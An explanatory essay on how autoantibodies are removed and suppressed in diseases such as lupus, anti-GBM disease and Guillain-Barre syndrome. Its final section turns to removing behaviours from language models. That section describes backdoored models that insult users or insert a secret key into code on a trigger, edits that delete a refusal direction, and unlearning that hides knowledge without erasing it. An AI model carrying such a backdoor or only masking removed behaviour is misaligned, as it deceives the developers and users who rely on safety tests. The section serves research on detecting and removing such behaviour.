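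Kawama and colleagues attribute overshoot to more B cells in the blood, activated memory B cells and weaker feedback inhibition, citing Dau's 1995 review *Immunologic rebound* among other sources. They also cite a patient with pemphigus, an autoimmune disease that blisters the skin, whose autoantibodies overshot within two weeks of plasma exchange. None of these cases shows whether the overshoot came from feedback or from a flare that would have happened anyway.

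Other patients on efgartigimod have done well. In *Real-World Case Series of Efgartigimod for Japanese Generalized Myasthenia Gravis*, a 40-year-old woman's receptor antibody fell from 76 to 32 nanomoles per litre over five cycles, with no change in her other medicines. *Efficacy and Safety of Efgartigimod for Patients With Myasthenia Gravis* followed 77 patients and reported no disease progression as an adverse event. An overshoot that makes patients much worse therefore seems uncommon on this drug, but doctors could miss a milder one unless they measured the antibody.

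### Timing cyclophosphamide to the rebound in lupus

Some doctors hoped to use a rebound to help the patient. In systemic lupus erythematosus, autoantibodies against DNA and other parts of the cell contribute to damage in the kidneys and elsewhere. The drug cyclophosphamide kills cells by damaging their DNA and is most effective against dividing cells. Euler, Schroeder and colleagues (1991) reasoned that an exchange would make the harmful B cells divide, leaving them more vulnerable to a large dose given soon afterwards. Euler and Guillevin (1994), in *Plasmapheresis and Subsequent Pulse Cyclophosphamide in Severe Systemic Lupus-Erythematosus*, hoped this synchronised treatment might eliminate these B cells.

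Euler, Schroeder and colleagues (1994) treated 14 patients with severe lupus. Each patient had three plasma exchanges of 60 millilitres per kilogram, or about one and a half plasma volumes per exchange, then 36 milligrams of cyclophosphamide per kilogram, and then six months of immunosuppressive tablets. All improved quickly. The doctors withdrew every immunosuppressant at month six, including corticosteroids, and eight patients remained free of treatment for a mean of 5.6 years. Such remissions are rare in severe lupus. But the study had no comparison group, and the very large dose of cyclophosphamide might have produced the remissions without the exchanges.

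*Immunomodulating effects of synchronised plasmapheresis* (1995) compared two lupus patients who had synchronised treatment with two who had cyclophosphamide alone. The share of B cells in the blood fell in both pairs, but the patients' cells produced less antibody in the laboratory only after synchronised treatment. This fits the theory. However, average disease scores fell by about two thirds in both pairs, and four patients are far too few to establish a difference.

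Wallace, Goldfinger and colleagues (1998), in *Randomized controlled trial of pulse/synchronization cyclophosphamide/apheresis for proliferative lupus nephritis*, tested the idea in 18 patients with lupus of the kidneys. All had six courses of cyclophosphamide over eight months, along with prednisone. Nine of them, chosen at random, also had a plasma exchange on each of the three days before every course. After 24 months, three of the nine patients in each group were in renal remission and two had progressed to end-stage kidney disease. Levels of antibodies against DNA improved in the exchange group, but no difference between the groups was statistically significant.

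Euler and Schroeder co-wrote the paper, so the negative result did not come from opponents of the method. The trial was very small, though. Three of the nine controls went into remission, so the exchange group would have needed eight remissions among its nine patients for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

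*Synchronised therapy and high-dose cyclophosphamide in proliferative lupus nephritis* (Danieli, Palmieri and colleagues, 2002) reports an open study that followed 28 patients for an average of four years. One group had an exchange before each monthly dose of cyclophosphamide for six months, and the other had the drug alone. At six months, 75% of the exchange group were in complete remission, against 31% of the others. At long-term follow-up the figures were 41% and 50%, a difference that chance could explain, and the exchange group had had more infections. If the treatment had eliminated the harmful cells, its early advantage should have lasted. It would explain the fading benefit if the exchanges removed antibody faster but timing the drug to follow them had no effect on those cells.

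The Lupus Plasmapheresis Study Group began a randomised international trial to test synchronised treatment against cyclophosphamide alone. In their interim report, Euler and Guillevin describe the trial as still under way and give no outcome. Wallace and colleagues cite preliminary results that Schroeder and others published as a short abstract in 1997, but no full report seems to have followed. The largest test of the idea has therefore contributed little usable evidence. According to *Indications and recent evidence for apheresis in children and adults*, the 2024 guidelines from KDIGO, an international organisation for kidney care, do not recommend plasma exchange for lupus of the kidneys.

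The treatment's failure in these trials does not rule out feedback. The harmful cells might divide after an exchange and still survive the drug, or most of the antibody might come from plasma cells that do not divide. But without support from these trials, the human evidence for feedback is weak. It is well established that autoantibodies return after an exchange, but not that they generally overshoot their earlier level. Doctors still have good reason to suppress production afterwards, because plasma cells working at their ordinary rate are enough to bring the antibody back.

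## Stopping antibody production as well as removing antibody

Helper T cells stimulate B cells to divide, and some of the descendants become plasma cells, which secrete antibody. Drugs can interrupt this sequence at several points. The cells a drug spares largely determine how quickly the antibody level falls and whether it rises again when treatment stops.

### Where the drugs act

Cyclophosphamide kills B cells and T cells as they divide, once the liver has converted it into its active form. Long-lived plasma cells do not divide, so most survive and keep secreting antibody. White cell counts usually reach their lowest point one to two weeks after a large dose. *Anti-glomerular basement membrane disease* (McAdoo and Pusey, 2025) advises giving each dose after that day's plasma exchange, because the exchange could otherwise remove the drug before the liver converts it.

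Rituximab is an antibody that binds CD20, a protein on the surface of B cells. *CAR T cells in pediatric systemic lupus erythematosus* (Simopoulou, Gkoutzourelas and Katsiari, 2025) reports that B cells carry CD20 from an early stage until they mature, but plasma cells do not. The drug therefore cuts off the supply of new plasma cells but leaves the existing ones in place. This probably explains why receptor antibody fell so late in the myasthenia patients who had lost nearly all their B cells. Rituximab also misses some B cells outside the blood. *CAR T-cell therapy in autoimmune diseases* (Wu, Xu-Monette and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found self-reactive B cells remaining after treatment, in the tonsils of lupus patients and the joint lining of people with rheumatoid arthritis. These remaining cells may explain why the disease often returns.

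Other treatments attack plasma cells directly. Bortezomib, a cancer drug, blocks the machinery cells use to dispose of faulty proteins, and plasma cells are unusually sensitive to this because they make so much protein. Newer treatments target BCMA, a protein on the surface of plasma cells. Both approaches also destroy plasma cells that make useful antibodies. Memory B cells that survive bortezomib can replace the lost plasma cells if the antigen is still present, as it is in autoimmune disease.

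Some drugs weaken the signals that B cells need. Belimumab blocks BAFF, a protein that helps B cells survive, while ciclosporin and tacrolimus stop T cells from becoming active, so they give B cells less help. Long-lived plasma cells depend much less on these signals. Corticosteroids such as prednisolone act on many immune cells and relieve inflammation within days, well before they have much effect on antibody levels.

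| Treatment | Main target | Cells it largely spares | Usual time course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | Dividing B and T cells | Long-lived plasma cells | White cells fall in one to two weeks, antibody over weeks |
| Rituximab | B cells with CD20 | Plasma cells, some B cells in tissues | B cells leave the blood in days to weeks, antibody falls over weeks to months |
| Bortezomib | Plasma cells | Many memory B cells | Antibody falls over weeks |
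| Belimumab | BAFF, a survival signal | Long-lived plasma cells, many memory B cells | Months |
| Corticosteroids | Inflammation and many immune cells | Long-lived plasma cells | Inflammation eases in days, antibody falls over weeks |

None of these drugs removes antibody already in the body, so doctors also need plasma exchange when a disease can destroy an organ within weeks.

### Anti-GBM disease

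Anti-GBM disease develops in one or two people per million each year. Autoantibodies bind a type of collagen in the glomerular basement membrane, a thin layer in the kidney's filters, and the disease can destroy the kidneys within weeks. The same collagen lines the air sacs of the lungs, and 40–60% of patients bleed into their lungs. Before doctors began to combine plasma exchange with immunosuppression in the 1970s, most patients died.

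McAdoo and Pusey recommend daily plasma exchange until the antibody is fully suppressed, which typically takes 14 days. Patients also take cyclophosphamide for two to three months and prednisolone in decreasing doses for six months. Doctors keep measuring the antibody after the last exchange and resume the exchanges if it rebounds.

The only randomised trial of adding exchange to the drugs dates from 1985. Johnson, Moore and colleagues gave 17 patients cyclophosphamide and prednisone, and eight of them also had plasma exchange. Two of those eight ended up on dialysis, compared with six of the nine who had drugs alone. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Antibody levels fell faster with exchange, but McAdoo and Pusey note that the groups were poorly matched for severity of kidney damage, so even the trend towards better kidney function is hard to interpret.

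The rest of the evidence comes from patients whose doctors chose their treatment. In a Chinese series of 448 patients that McAdoo and Pusey cite, those who had exchange were about 70% less likely to die over a given period, after adjustment for other differences. In a Japanese study of 207 patients on dialysis, 10.7% of those given exchange and steroids died in hospital, compared with 28.2% of those given steroids without exchange. Doctors may have withheld exchange from patients who were too ill to benefit, which would exaggerate its effect. Still, results are similar in several countries, and the disease is so dangerous that few doctors would now withhold exchange to test it.

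The evidence for cyclophosphamide is also observational, but antibody measurements help explain why patients need both treatments. *Long-Term Outcome of Anti-Glomerular Basement Membrane Antibody Disease Treated with Immunoadsorption* (Biesenbach, Kain and colleagues, 2014) reports on ten patients in Vienna who had steroids, usually with cyclophosphamide, and whose plasma was passed through columns that bind antibody. Each session lowered the autoantibody by 71–86%, and it became undetectable in every patient within two to nine sessions.

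They also estimated how much new antibody a 66-year-old woman was making. They measured her antibody level straight after each session, about twelve hours later, and just before the next session. They attributed the rise in the first twelve hours to redistribution from the tissues, and any later rise to production. By this measure, production had fallen substantially after four daily sessions and was negligible after five. If redistribution takes longer than twelve hours, as the rates measured for IgG suggest, the method would overstate production, so the error does not undermine the result. However, her antibody level was by then below the test's threshold for a positive result, so a little remaining production would be hard to detect.

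Antibody production that stops within a week is more likely to have come from short-lived antibody-secreting cells than from long-lived plasma cells, which neither cyclophosphamide nor steroids would have killed so quickly. The Vienna patients' doctors started removal and suppression together, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Biesenbach and colleagues cite earlier work by Peters and others in which the combination shortened antibody production more than either treatment did alone.

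Another Vienna patient, a 19-year-old man, had to stop cyclophosphamide because of anaemia. His doctors continued the column treatment at a lower intensity, for 45 sessions over a year, and his antibody stayed undetectable. So removal can replace suppression for a time, but in this case it took nearly one hospital session a week.

*The effect of frequent plasmapheresis in a patient with anti-glomerular basement membrane* (Tian, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman whose antibody was still present after 14 sessions and disappeared only after 25. The paper reports high-dose steroids at the start and monthly cyclophosphamide after she left hospital, so the drug that acts most strongly on antibody production may have come late. Her kidneys recovered although 31 of the 32 filters in her biopsy were badly damaged, and she was still well five years later. A fixed course of 14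 exchanges would have ended before her antibody cleared, though a single case is not enough to establish that the extra sessions saved her kidneys.

Once the antibody has gone, it seldom comes back. McAdoo and Pusey put the relapse rate below 3%, with most relapses in people who still inhale irritants such as cigarette smoke, and most patients need no long-term immunosuppression. This is unusual for an autoimmune disease. Production of this antibody tends to stop in time even without treatment, and the drugs mainly make it stop sooner. But relapses can come late, and one of the Vienna patients was well for eight years before the antibody and the lung bleeding returned.

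Between 30 and 40% of patients also have ANCA, autoantibodies against proteins in white blood cells, which cause a different form of blood vessel inflammation. In a European study that followed patients for a median of 4.8 years, those with both antibodies relapsed about as often as people with ANCA disease alone, and none of those with only the anti-GBM antibody relapsed. Anti-GBM patients with and without ANCA receive the same initial treatment, but those with ANCA need maintenance immunosuppression afterwards because the ANCA disease persists.

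Doctors have also tried rituximab. *Efficacy and Safety of Rituximab in Antiglomerular Basement Membrane Disease* covered 67 patients given the drug, 91% of whom survived, according to McAdoo and Pusey. Almost all also had plasma exchange and steroids, and about half had cyclophosphamide, so it is unclear how much rituximab itself helped. *Rituximab is associated with accelerated dialysis independence in anti-glomerular basement membrane disease* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 patients who had rituximab on top of the usual treatment with 52 who did not, and linked the drug to an earlier end to dialysis. McAdoo and Pusey still reserve it mainly for patients who cannot take cyclophosphamide or whose disease resists it.

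### Removing antibody within hours

If antibody destroys the kidneys, removing it faster should save more of them. Imlifidase, an enzyme from the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*, made it possible to test this because it cuts every IgG molecule in the blood into two fragments within two to six hours. It can also cut antibody already attached to the kidney, which plasma exchange cannot remove. The fragment that binds the kidney may stay there, but it has lost the part that recruits other immune defences.

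The enzyme does not affect the cells that make antibody. *Highly sensitized kidney transplant candidates* describes its effect as transient and notes that immune memory survives. In GOOD-IDES-01, the enzyme's first trial in anti-GBM disease, 15 patients with very poor kidney function received one dose along with cyclophosphamide and steroids. Their antibody fell within six hours. According to *Complement activation in anti-glomerular basement membrane disease before and after treatment*, it returned in ten of them one to four weeks later, and those ten had to restart plasma exchange.

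Even so, 67% of the patients were alive and off dialysis after six months, compared with 18% of matched patients from earlier years. This led to GOOD-IDES-02, a randomised trial with 50 patients. All had an estimated kidney filtration rate below 20 millilitres a minute; a healthy young adult's is 90 or more. Both groups were to receive plasma exchange, cyclophosphamide and steroids. According to the trial's entry in CTIS, a register of clinical trials in the European Union, one group would receive a dose of imlifidase instead of the first exchange.

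In December 2025, Hansa Biopharma, which makes the enzyme, announced that the trial had missed its main endpoint, kidney filtration after six months. *Hansa provides update on Pivotal Phase 3 trial in anti-glomerular basement membrane* (2025) states that about 60% of the 25 patients given imlifidase were off dialysis at six months, and that the 25 controls did similarly well. The company had assumed when planning the trial that only 20–25% of patients on standard treatment would be off dialysis.

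The historical comparison in the first trial had therefore been misleading. Controls in the second trial received immediate, intensive plasma exchange, unlike many earlier patients. The trial also excluded people who had passed almost no urine for more than 24 hours, a group whose kidneys rarely recover. Its coordinating investigator, Mårten Segelmark, concluded that patients clearly benefit from more aggressive treatment than they have had in the past. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on the same kind of historical comparison that made imlifidase look so effective.

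Antibody probably fell quickly in the control group too. In the French vasculitis patients, some of whom had anti-GBM disease, seven sessions cleared nearly all the autoantibody from the blood. Seven daily sessions take a week, so the enzyme could spare the kidneys perhaps a week of exposure to high antibody levels. Fierce Pharma's *Hansa falls short in bid to push EU-approved kidney transplant drug* quotes analysts at the bank Jefferies, who similarly suggested that imlifidase might overlap with early, aggressive exchange.

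Removing antibody also cannot undo some of the damage. By the time patients join such a trial, white blood cells have often invaded the filters and scars have begun to form. McAdoo and Pusey cite a series of 71 patients who were all treated with exchange and both types of drug. After a year, 95% of those with moderately reduced kidney function still had working kidneys, but only 8% of those who already needed dialysis recovered. For many patients, the delay before diagnosis probably matters more than whether treatment takes six hours or a week.

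The result does not rule out a benefit. If 60% of the patients in each group were off dialysis, a trial of this size could not exclude a true difference of up to about 27 percentage points in either direction. But the result makes it unlikely that the enzyme can triple the number of patients who avoid dialysis, which the first trial had suggested was possible.

### When exchange adds nothing to the drugs

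Lupus of the kidneys seemed a good candidate for plasma exchange, because autoantibodies and their antigens form deposits in the kidneys' filters. In 1992, Lewis, Hunsicker and colleagues published a controlled trial of 86 patients with severe disease. All received prednisone and cyclophosphamide, and 40, chosen at random, also had three exchanges a week for four weeks.

Antibodies against DNA fell faster in the exchange group, but the patients did no better. After an average of about two and a half years, eight of the 40 exchange patients had died and ten had developed kidney failure. Among the 46 who received only the drugs, six had died and eight had developed kidney failure. Chance could easily explain these small differences in favour of the drugs alone. With so few deaths and kidney failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. However, later trials that timed cyclophosphamide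 to follow the exchanges also found no lasting benefit.

The difference from anti-GBM disease is probably due to how the damage happens. In anti-GBM disease, one antibody binds one target and can ruin the kidneys within weeks, so lowering its level faster can save tissue. Lupus patients make many autoantibodies. T cells and other immune cells also contribute to the damage, which usually builds up over months or years, so four weeks of lower antibody levels cover only a small part of that time. Once the drugs had taken effect, both groups were receiving much the same treatment.

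### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Weakness usually spreads upwards from the legs over days or weeks, and about a quarter of patients need a ventilator. The syndrome often follows an infection. Some strains of *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, carry surface sugars that resemble sugars on human nerves, so antibodies against the bacterium can also bind to the nerves.

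Once the infection has cleared, the immune response to it fades and antibody levels fall over the following weeks or months. Most people have only one episode. Because antibody production is already falling by itself, most of the antibody that an exchange removes is not replaced.

In 1985, the Guillain-Barré Syndrome Study Group published a North American trial that randomised 245 patients to plasma exchange or supportive care. The median time until they could walk unaided was 53 days with exchange and 85 days without. In 1997, a French group reported a trial that compared different numbers of sessions in 556 patients. Two exchanges were better than none in mild disease, four were better than two in moderate disease, and six were no better than four in severe disease. If the cells had kept producing antibody at the full rate, extra sessions should have helped more.

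Corticosteroids do not help, although they suppress the immune system and relieve many other autoimmune diseases. A 1993 trial in 242 patients found no meaningful difference between high-dose methylprednisolone and placebo, and smaller trials suggested that steroid tablets might even slow recovery. The exact reason is unknown, but steroids can weaken muscles and may hinder the immune cells that clear damaged nerve tissue so that nerves can regrow. Antibody production is also already fading, so an immunosuppressive drug has less to achieve.

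About one patient in ten gets worse again within two months of improving, and doctors often repeat the treatment. If the weakness keeps returning or progresses for more than eight weeks, they consider a related disease, chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy. Plasma exchange helps many patients with this disease too, but they often deteriorate within weeks of the last session, so they usually need continuing treatment. Corticosteroids do work in this disease. Exchange removes antibody in the same way in both diseases, but its benefit lasts only if the immune attack has ended.

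### Removing the B cells and letting them grow back

Most autoimmune diseases persist, so patients usually take immunosuppressive drugs for years. *From lifelong immunosuppression to long-term drug-free remission* (Scherlinger and Simon, 2026) reports that fewer than 15% of people with lupus reach a sustained remission without drugs. CAR T-cell treatment, developed for blood cancers, is meant to end the disease with one infusion.

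A chimeric antigen receptor, or CAR, is an artificial receptor that directs a T cell to kill cells with a chosen surface protein. Doctors collect the patient's T cells, and a laboratory uses a modified virus to give them the gene for a receptor that binds CD19, a protein found on most B cells. The laboratory then grows the cells for about twelve days, while the patient has a few days of chemotherapy to make room for them. Back in the body, the engineered cells multiply and kill B cells in the tissues as well as the blood. Simopoulou and colleagues cite work that found no B cells in lymph nodes after this treatment, whereas some remained after rituximab.

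*CD19 CAR-T cells for treatment-refractory autoimmune diseases* (Müller, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the CASTLE trial in 24 patients. Ten had lupus, nine had systemic sclerosis, which hardens the skin and scars internal organs, and five had inflammatory muscle disease. A median of four earlier treatments had failed or caused intolerable side effects. The patients stopped their immunosuppressive drugs before the infusion, and four of those with lupus had a flare while waiting.

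B cells disappeared from the blood after a median of seven days and began to return after about twelve weeks. By then, the engineered T cells were usually undetectable. After six months, 22 of the 24 patients had met the trial's target for their disease. No patient relapsed or resumed immunosuppression during follow-up, which lasted a median of 13 months and a maximum of 23.

The trial had no control group, but nine out of ten people with severe lupus would be very unlikely to go into remission spontaneously. It is less certain how long the remissions last. None of the 24 patients relapsed, but the true relapse rate over a similar period could still be as high as 12%. A few people have been followed for longer, and Bachl, Hagen and Schett (2026) report in *Progress and promise of CAR-T cell treatment in autoimmune diseases* that the first patient, treated for lupus in March 2021, has been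 in remission without drugs for five years. A larger trial, BREAKFREE-1, treated 71 people with the same three types of disease. *Anti-CD19 CAR T-cell therapy for autoimmune diseases* reports that B cells disappeared completely in that trial too, and that immature ones then returned.

In CASTLE, antibodies against DNA disappeared in all ten lupus patients within six months. But antibodies against measles, tetanus and other targets of past vaccination stayed at their old levels, even in patients who had no infusions of donor antibody. Long-lived plasma cells usually lack CD19, so they survive the treatment and continue to protect the patient. The difference suggests that the antibodies against DNA came mostly from cells that carried CD19 or that needed constant replacement by such cells.

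Some autoantibodies fell only moderately, including those against Ro and La, two proteins inside cells. Müller and colleagues suggest that plasma cells without CD19 make much of this antibody. The patients still stayed well, so these antibodies may do little harm, or B cells may drive the disease in other ways, such as by presenting antigen to T cells.

Relapses have occurred outside the trial. *Application and Challenges of Chimeric Antigen Receptor T Cell Therapy* describes a patient with an autoimmune disease of the muscles and lungs who went into remission after treatment with T cells directed at CD19, then relapsed. A second infusion of the same cells failed, but T cells directed at BCMA, which is present on plasma cells, brought a second remission without drugs. Surviving plasma cells would explain this sequence, but the patient's immune system might also have begun to reject the CD19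 cells.

Researchers have therefore tried to remove both types of source. *Beyond Hematology* cites a study in which T cells directed at both CD19 and BCMA kept most of the lupus patients free of symptoms and drugs, with follow-up of up to 46 months. In another study, twelve patients received T cells against each target in turn and had no flares, but the median follow-up was only about four months. Without a direct comparison, nobody can say whether killing the plasma cells as well makes remission last longer. Bachl and colleagues warn that killing these cells also destroys protection from earlier vaccinations, so patients may need new vaccinations and infusions of donor antibody.

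Many researchers call the outcome an "immune reset". In the 13 CASTLE patients with enough B cells to compare before and after, more than 90% of the returning cells were naive (they had not yet responded to an antigen), and memory B cells had almost vanished. The bone marrow had made a new population with little memory of past immune responses. This fits the idea of a reset but does not show that the new population will remain harmless. The patient's genes have not changed and the antigen is still there. Simopoulou and colleagues note that it is unknown whether continuous exposure to that antigen will eventually produce self-reactive B cells again.

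Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-T cell therapy for autoimmune diseases*, treat the reset as a hypothesis that still needs testing by following patients' immune cells over time. They list several ways disease could return, including surviving plasma cells, B cells that escaped in the tissues, and new self-reactive memory cells. Scherlinger and Simon use "reset" only for a long drug-free remission with lasting changes in the immune system, and say its biological basis remains unsettled. Most patients have not yet had enough follow-up to meet that definition.

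### The risk of infection

Drugs that suppress harmful antibody production usually also weaken defences against infection. One of the ten Vienna patients died of an infection after treatment had cleared the autoantibody. People who take cyclophosphamide with high-dose steroids can develop *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a fungal infection that rarely affects healthy people. *Pneumocystis pneumonia secondary to intensive immunosuppression treatment for anti-GBM disease* reports such a case. McAdoo and Pusey recommend a preventive antibiotic during this treatment.

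CAR T-cell treatment replaces years of suppression with a shorter but deeper loss of B cells. The 24 patients in CASTLE had 60 infections, most of them mild ones of the nose and throat. Seven patients needed infusions of donor antibody because their own levels had fallen too far or they had repeated infections. In one woman with lupus, a dormant virus, cytomegalovirus, became active again after the CAR T-cell infusion. She recovered from the infection but was left with permanent kidney damage, to which a lupus flare and very high blood pressure had also contributed. Four patients still had no B cells after six months, although B cells returned in two of them soon afterwards.

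Doctors have to weigh these risks against how much suppression can still help. In anti-GBM disease, McAdoo and Pusey always treat patients who are bleeding into their lungs, because at least 90% of them respond. The kidneys almost never recover in patients who have no lung bleeding, already depend on dialysis and have damage in every filter in the biopsy. For younger patients in this group, McAdoo and Pusey consider a short trial of treatment reasonable, with the drugs tapered if the kidneys don't improve within two to four weeks.

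## Removing a behaviour from a trained model, and what remains

Doctors can measure how much autoantibody is left in the blood after a plasma exchange, but developers have no comparable measurement for a harmful behaviour in a language model. They give the model test prompts and count the bad answers, but a low count can have several explanations. Developers have four main ways of trying to remove a behaviour.

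| Method | What it changes | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron ablation | Chosen activations, every time the model runs | How far the behaviour, or the probability of a particular answer, falls |
| Directional projection | One direction in the activations, or the weights that write it | Rate of the behaviour, plus scores on general ability and safety |
| Unlearning | Weights, through training against unwanted text | Accuracy on questions about that text, or similarity to a model that never saw it |
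| Corrective fine-tuning | Weights, through training on good examples | Rate of bad answers to prompts kept out of training |

### Switching off neurons

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a token's list of activations. Neurons produce some of these results. Each neuron calculates one number, *a*, from the current list, multiplies a fixed list of weights by *a*, and adds the product to the list of activations. If researchers set *a* to zero, the neuron adds nothing.

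Setting a neuron to zero can damage unrelated abilities. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on ordinary text and 6 on text that leads to a harmful answer. Setting it to zero removes the difference of 1, but also the 5 that later layers normally receive. Researchers can set the neuron to its average instead. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats any such replacement as a dose, whose size depends on how far it moves the neuron from its original value.

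Other parts of the network may also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers switched off one attention layer, which carries information between tokens, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of this compensation to neurons in the last layer. The compensation happens without any training because later parts of the network respond to their changed input.

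Some of this compensation may come from components that opposed the removed one and now have less to oppose. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of an answer, a second subtracts 4 and the rest add 2, for a total of 8. Removing the first would lower the score to −2 if the others stayed the same. But if the second now subtracts only 1, the score is 1. Whether the remaining components add more or subtract less, switching off the component that contributes most to a behaviour may reduce it less than researchers expect.

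### Deleting a direction

Many behaviours depend on large numbers of neurons, so researchers often delete a direction instead. They run the model on prompts that produce the behaviour and on prompts that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction *d* of length one. The projection

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

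then removes the part of any list of activations *h* that lies along *d*.

If there are only two activations, with *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (4, 2), the dot product *h* · *d* is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, so *h*′ = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). The dot product of *h*′ with *d* is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so *h*′ has no component along *d*.

The deletion also changes any property whose direction overlaps with *d*. If the first activation alone measured the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, it would have fallen from 4 to 1.6. A property at right angles to *d*, such as one along (0.8, −0.6), keeps its value of 2.

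*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed how to make the deletion permanent. Let *W* be a matrix of weights whose output a layer adds to the activations. Replacing it with

*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

stops it from writing anything along *d*. If researchers edit every such matrix in this way, the model behaves as if they had projected out *d* each time it ran.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) adapted this edit to remove backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They trained two small models to insult the user, refuse an ordinary request or insert a secret key into code when the trigger was present. The models did so on about 99% of triggered prompts. The edit cut this rate to 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, while fine-tuning on ordinary good examples left it at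 69% and 65%.

The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that govern refusal. In one test, deleting it raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. Kim, Lampos and Drayson therefore subtracted only along the part of the backdoor direction at right angles to four refusal directions. In the two-activation example, this would turn (4, 2) into (4, −3), which has no component along *d* but keeps the refusal value of 4. With a further correction, the rise was 6 points. The method works only if the trigger is known, because researchers find the direction by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones.

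### Training against unwanted text

Many papers use "unlearning" broadly to mean changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour. The simplest method, gradient ascent, makes unwanted text less probable by reversing the usual training step on that text, to θ → θ + η*g*.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, warn that gradient ascent can seriously damage a model. The loss, −log *p*, has no upper limit, so the method keeps pushing even when the text is already very improbable. Developers therefore also train on text that the model should continue to handle well. They minimise

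−L(unwanted text) + λL(text to keep),

where λ sets the importance of the second part.

Negative preference optimisation, a variant of gradient ascent, scales down its steps as the unwanted text becomes less probable. Let *r* be the current probability of the unwanted text divided by its original probability. The method multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable.

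Other methods scramble the model's representation of a topic. Representation misdirection trains the model to move its activations for unwanted text, at a chosen layer, towards a random vector, so that later layers receive little usable information about the topic. The training also keeps activations for other text close to their original values.

A damaged model can do well on a narrow test of unlearning. He et al. measured how often a planted hint made a model switch from the right answer to the wrong one. Gradient ascent reduced this rate from 71.9% to 0.6% in Qwen3-4B, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so it had stopped giving the right option as well as the planted one. In the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was still 44.7% after gradient ascent.

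### Training on good examples

Corrective fine-tuning trains a model on good answers to prompts that used to produce bad ones. This worked much better on Qwen3-4B, where He and colleagues cut cheating to 3.9% while the model still answered 45.6% of hinted questions correctly.

Correction taught GPT-OSS-20B to resist hints better than it did before any training to cheat. The original model switched to the planted option 26.1% of the time, while the corrected model did so 5.9% of the time. A comparison with only the cheating model would not have shown this improvement.

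The training examples can also differ in ways unrelated to good behaviour. Rao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They found that differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the effect of adding a few good examples, which had at first seemed to remove the behaviour almost immediately.

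### What a clean test can mean

If a model gives no bad answers on a test, the behaviour may be absent, or earlier layers may still form the bad answer while later ones suppress it. The behaviour may also appear only in contexts the test left out. Or researchers may have disabled one part of the network while another part can still produce the behaviour. These explanations can overlap, and each requires different evidence to confirm.

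| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Absent | On many kinds of prompt, the model matches one that never learned the behaviour |
| Masked at the output | Earlier activations still carry the bad answer |
| Confined to some contexts | Prompts that resemble the original training bring it back |
| Held in another part of the network | Ablating other components matters more than it did before the removal |

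In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps to explain masking. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented authors and another on the same facts with 5% left out. The second copy still predicted 61% of the answer tokens for the missing facts, presumably because many were easy to guess. When the researchers inserted the first copy's activations for a single token at one layer into the second copy, the second copy predicted every answer token correctly.

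Kim, Shen and colleagues found that the answer had already formed at an intermediate layer, though which layer varied widely between tokens. The later layers mostly converted it into output. Unlearning that changes only those later layers could therefore hide the answer while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a simpler case, a network that reports which attributes an input has. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting one attribute, but could sometimes make it report that attribute correctly again by changing a single constant. Suppose the network reports the attribute when its score is above zero, and the score is 3 when the attribute is present and −1 when it is absent. If training lowers both scores by 5, the network never reports the attribute. But the scores still differ by 4, so adding 5 to both makes the network report the attribute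 correctly again.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found recoverable information in the middle layers after most of the approximate unlearning methods it tested, even when the unlearning looked successful from the models' outputs. This is not always a failure, because a model may need to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, but it matters if a developer claims to have deleted the knowledge.

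### When "unlearning" only suppresses

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for removing the influence of specified training examples. The resulting model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without those examples. Training a model to refuse questions about them, or to answer wrongly, does not meet this standard.

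Popular unlearning benchmarks often don't test whether a model behaves like one retrained without the unwanted data. TOFU, which uses invented authors, includes this comparison, but several later papers used TOFU without it. WMDP tests suppression, because it measures whether accuracy falls on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity without comparing the model with one that never saw the relevant data. A model that refuses everything can also do well on tests that reward wrong or missing answers, whereas a properly retrained model might still answer some questions from general knowledge.

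Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can sharply change the results. Kim, Shen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B unlearn 10% of the TOFU data and tested it statistically against a model trained without that data. With negative preference optimisation, the test detected a clear difference between the two models (*p* = 0.00). With their own method, it detected no difference on the one measure it used (*p* = 0.72). The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no existing method reliably achieves the equivalent of retraining.

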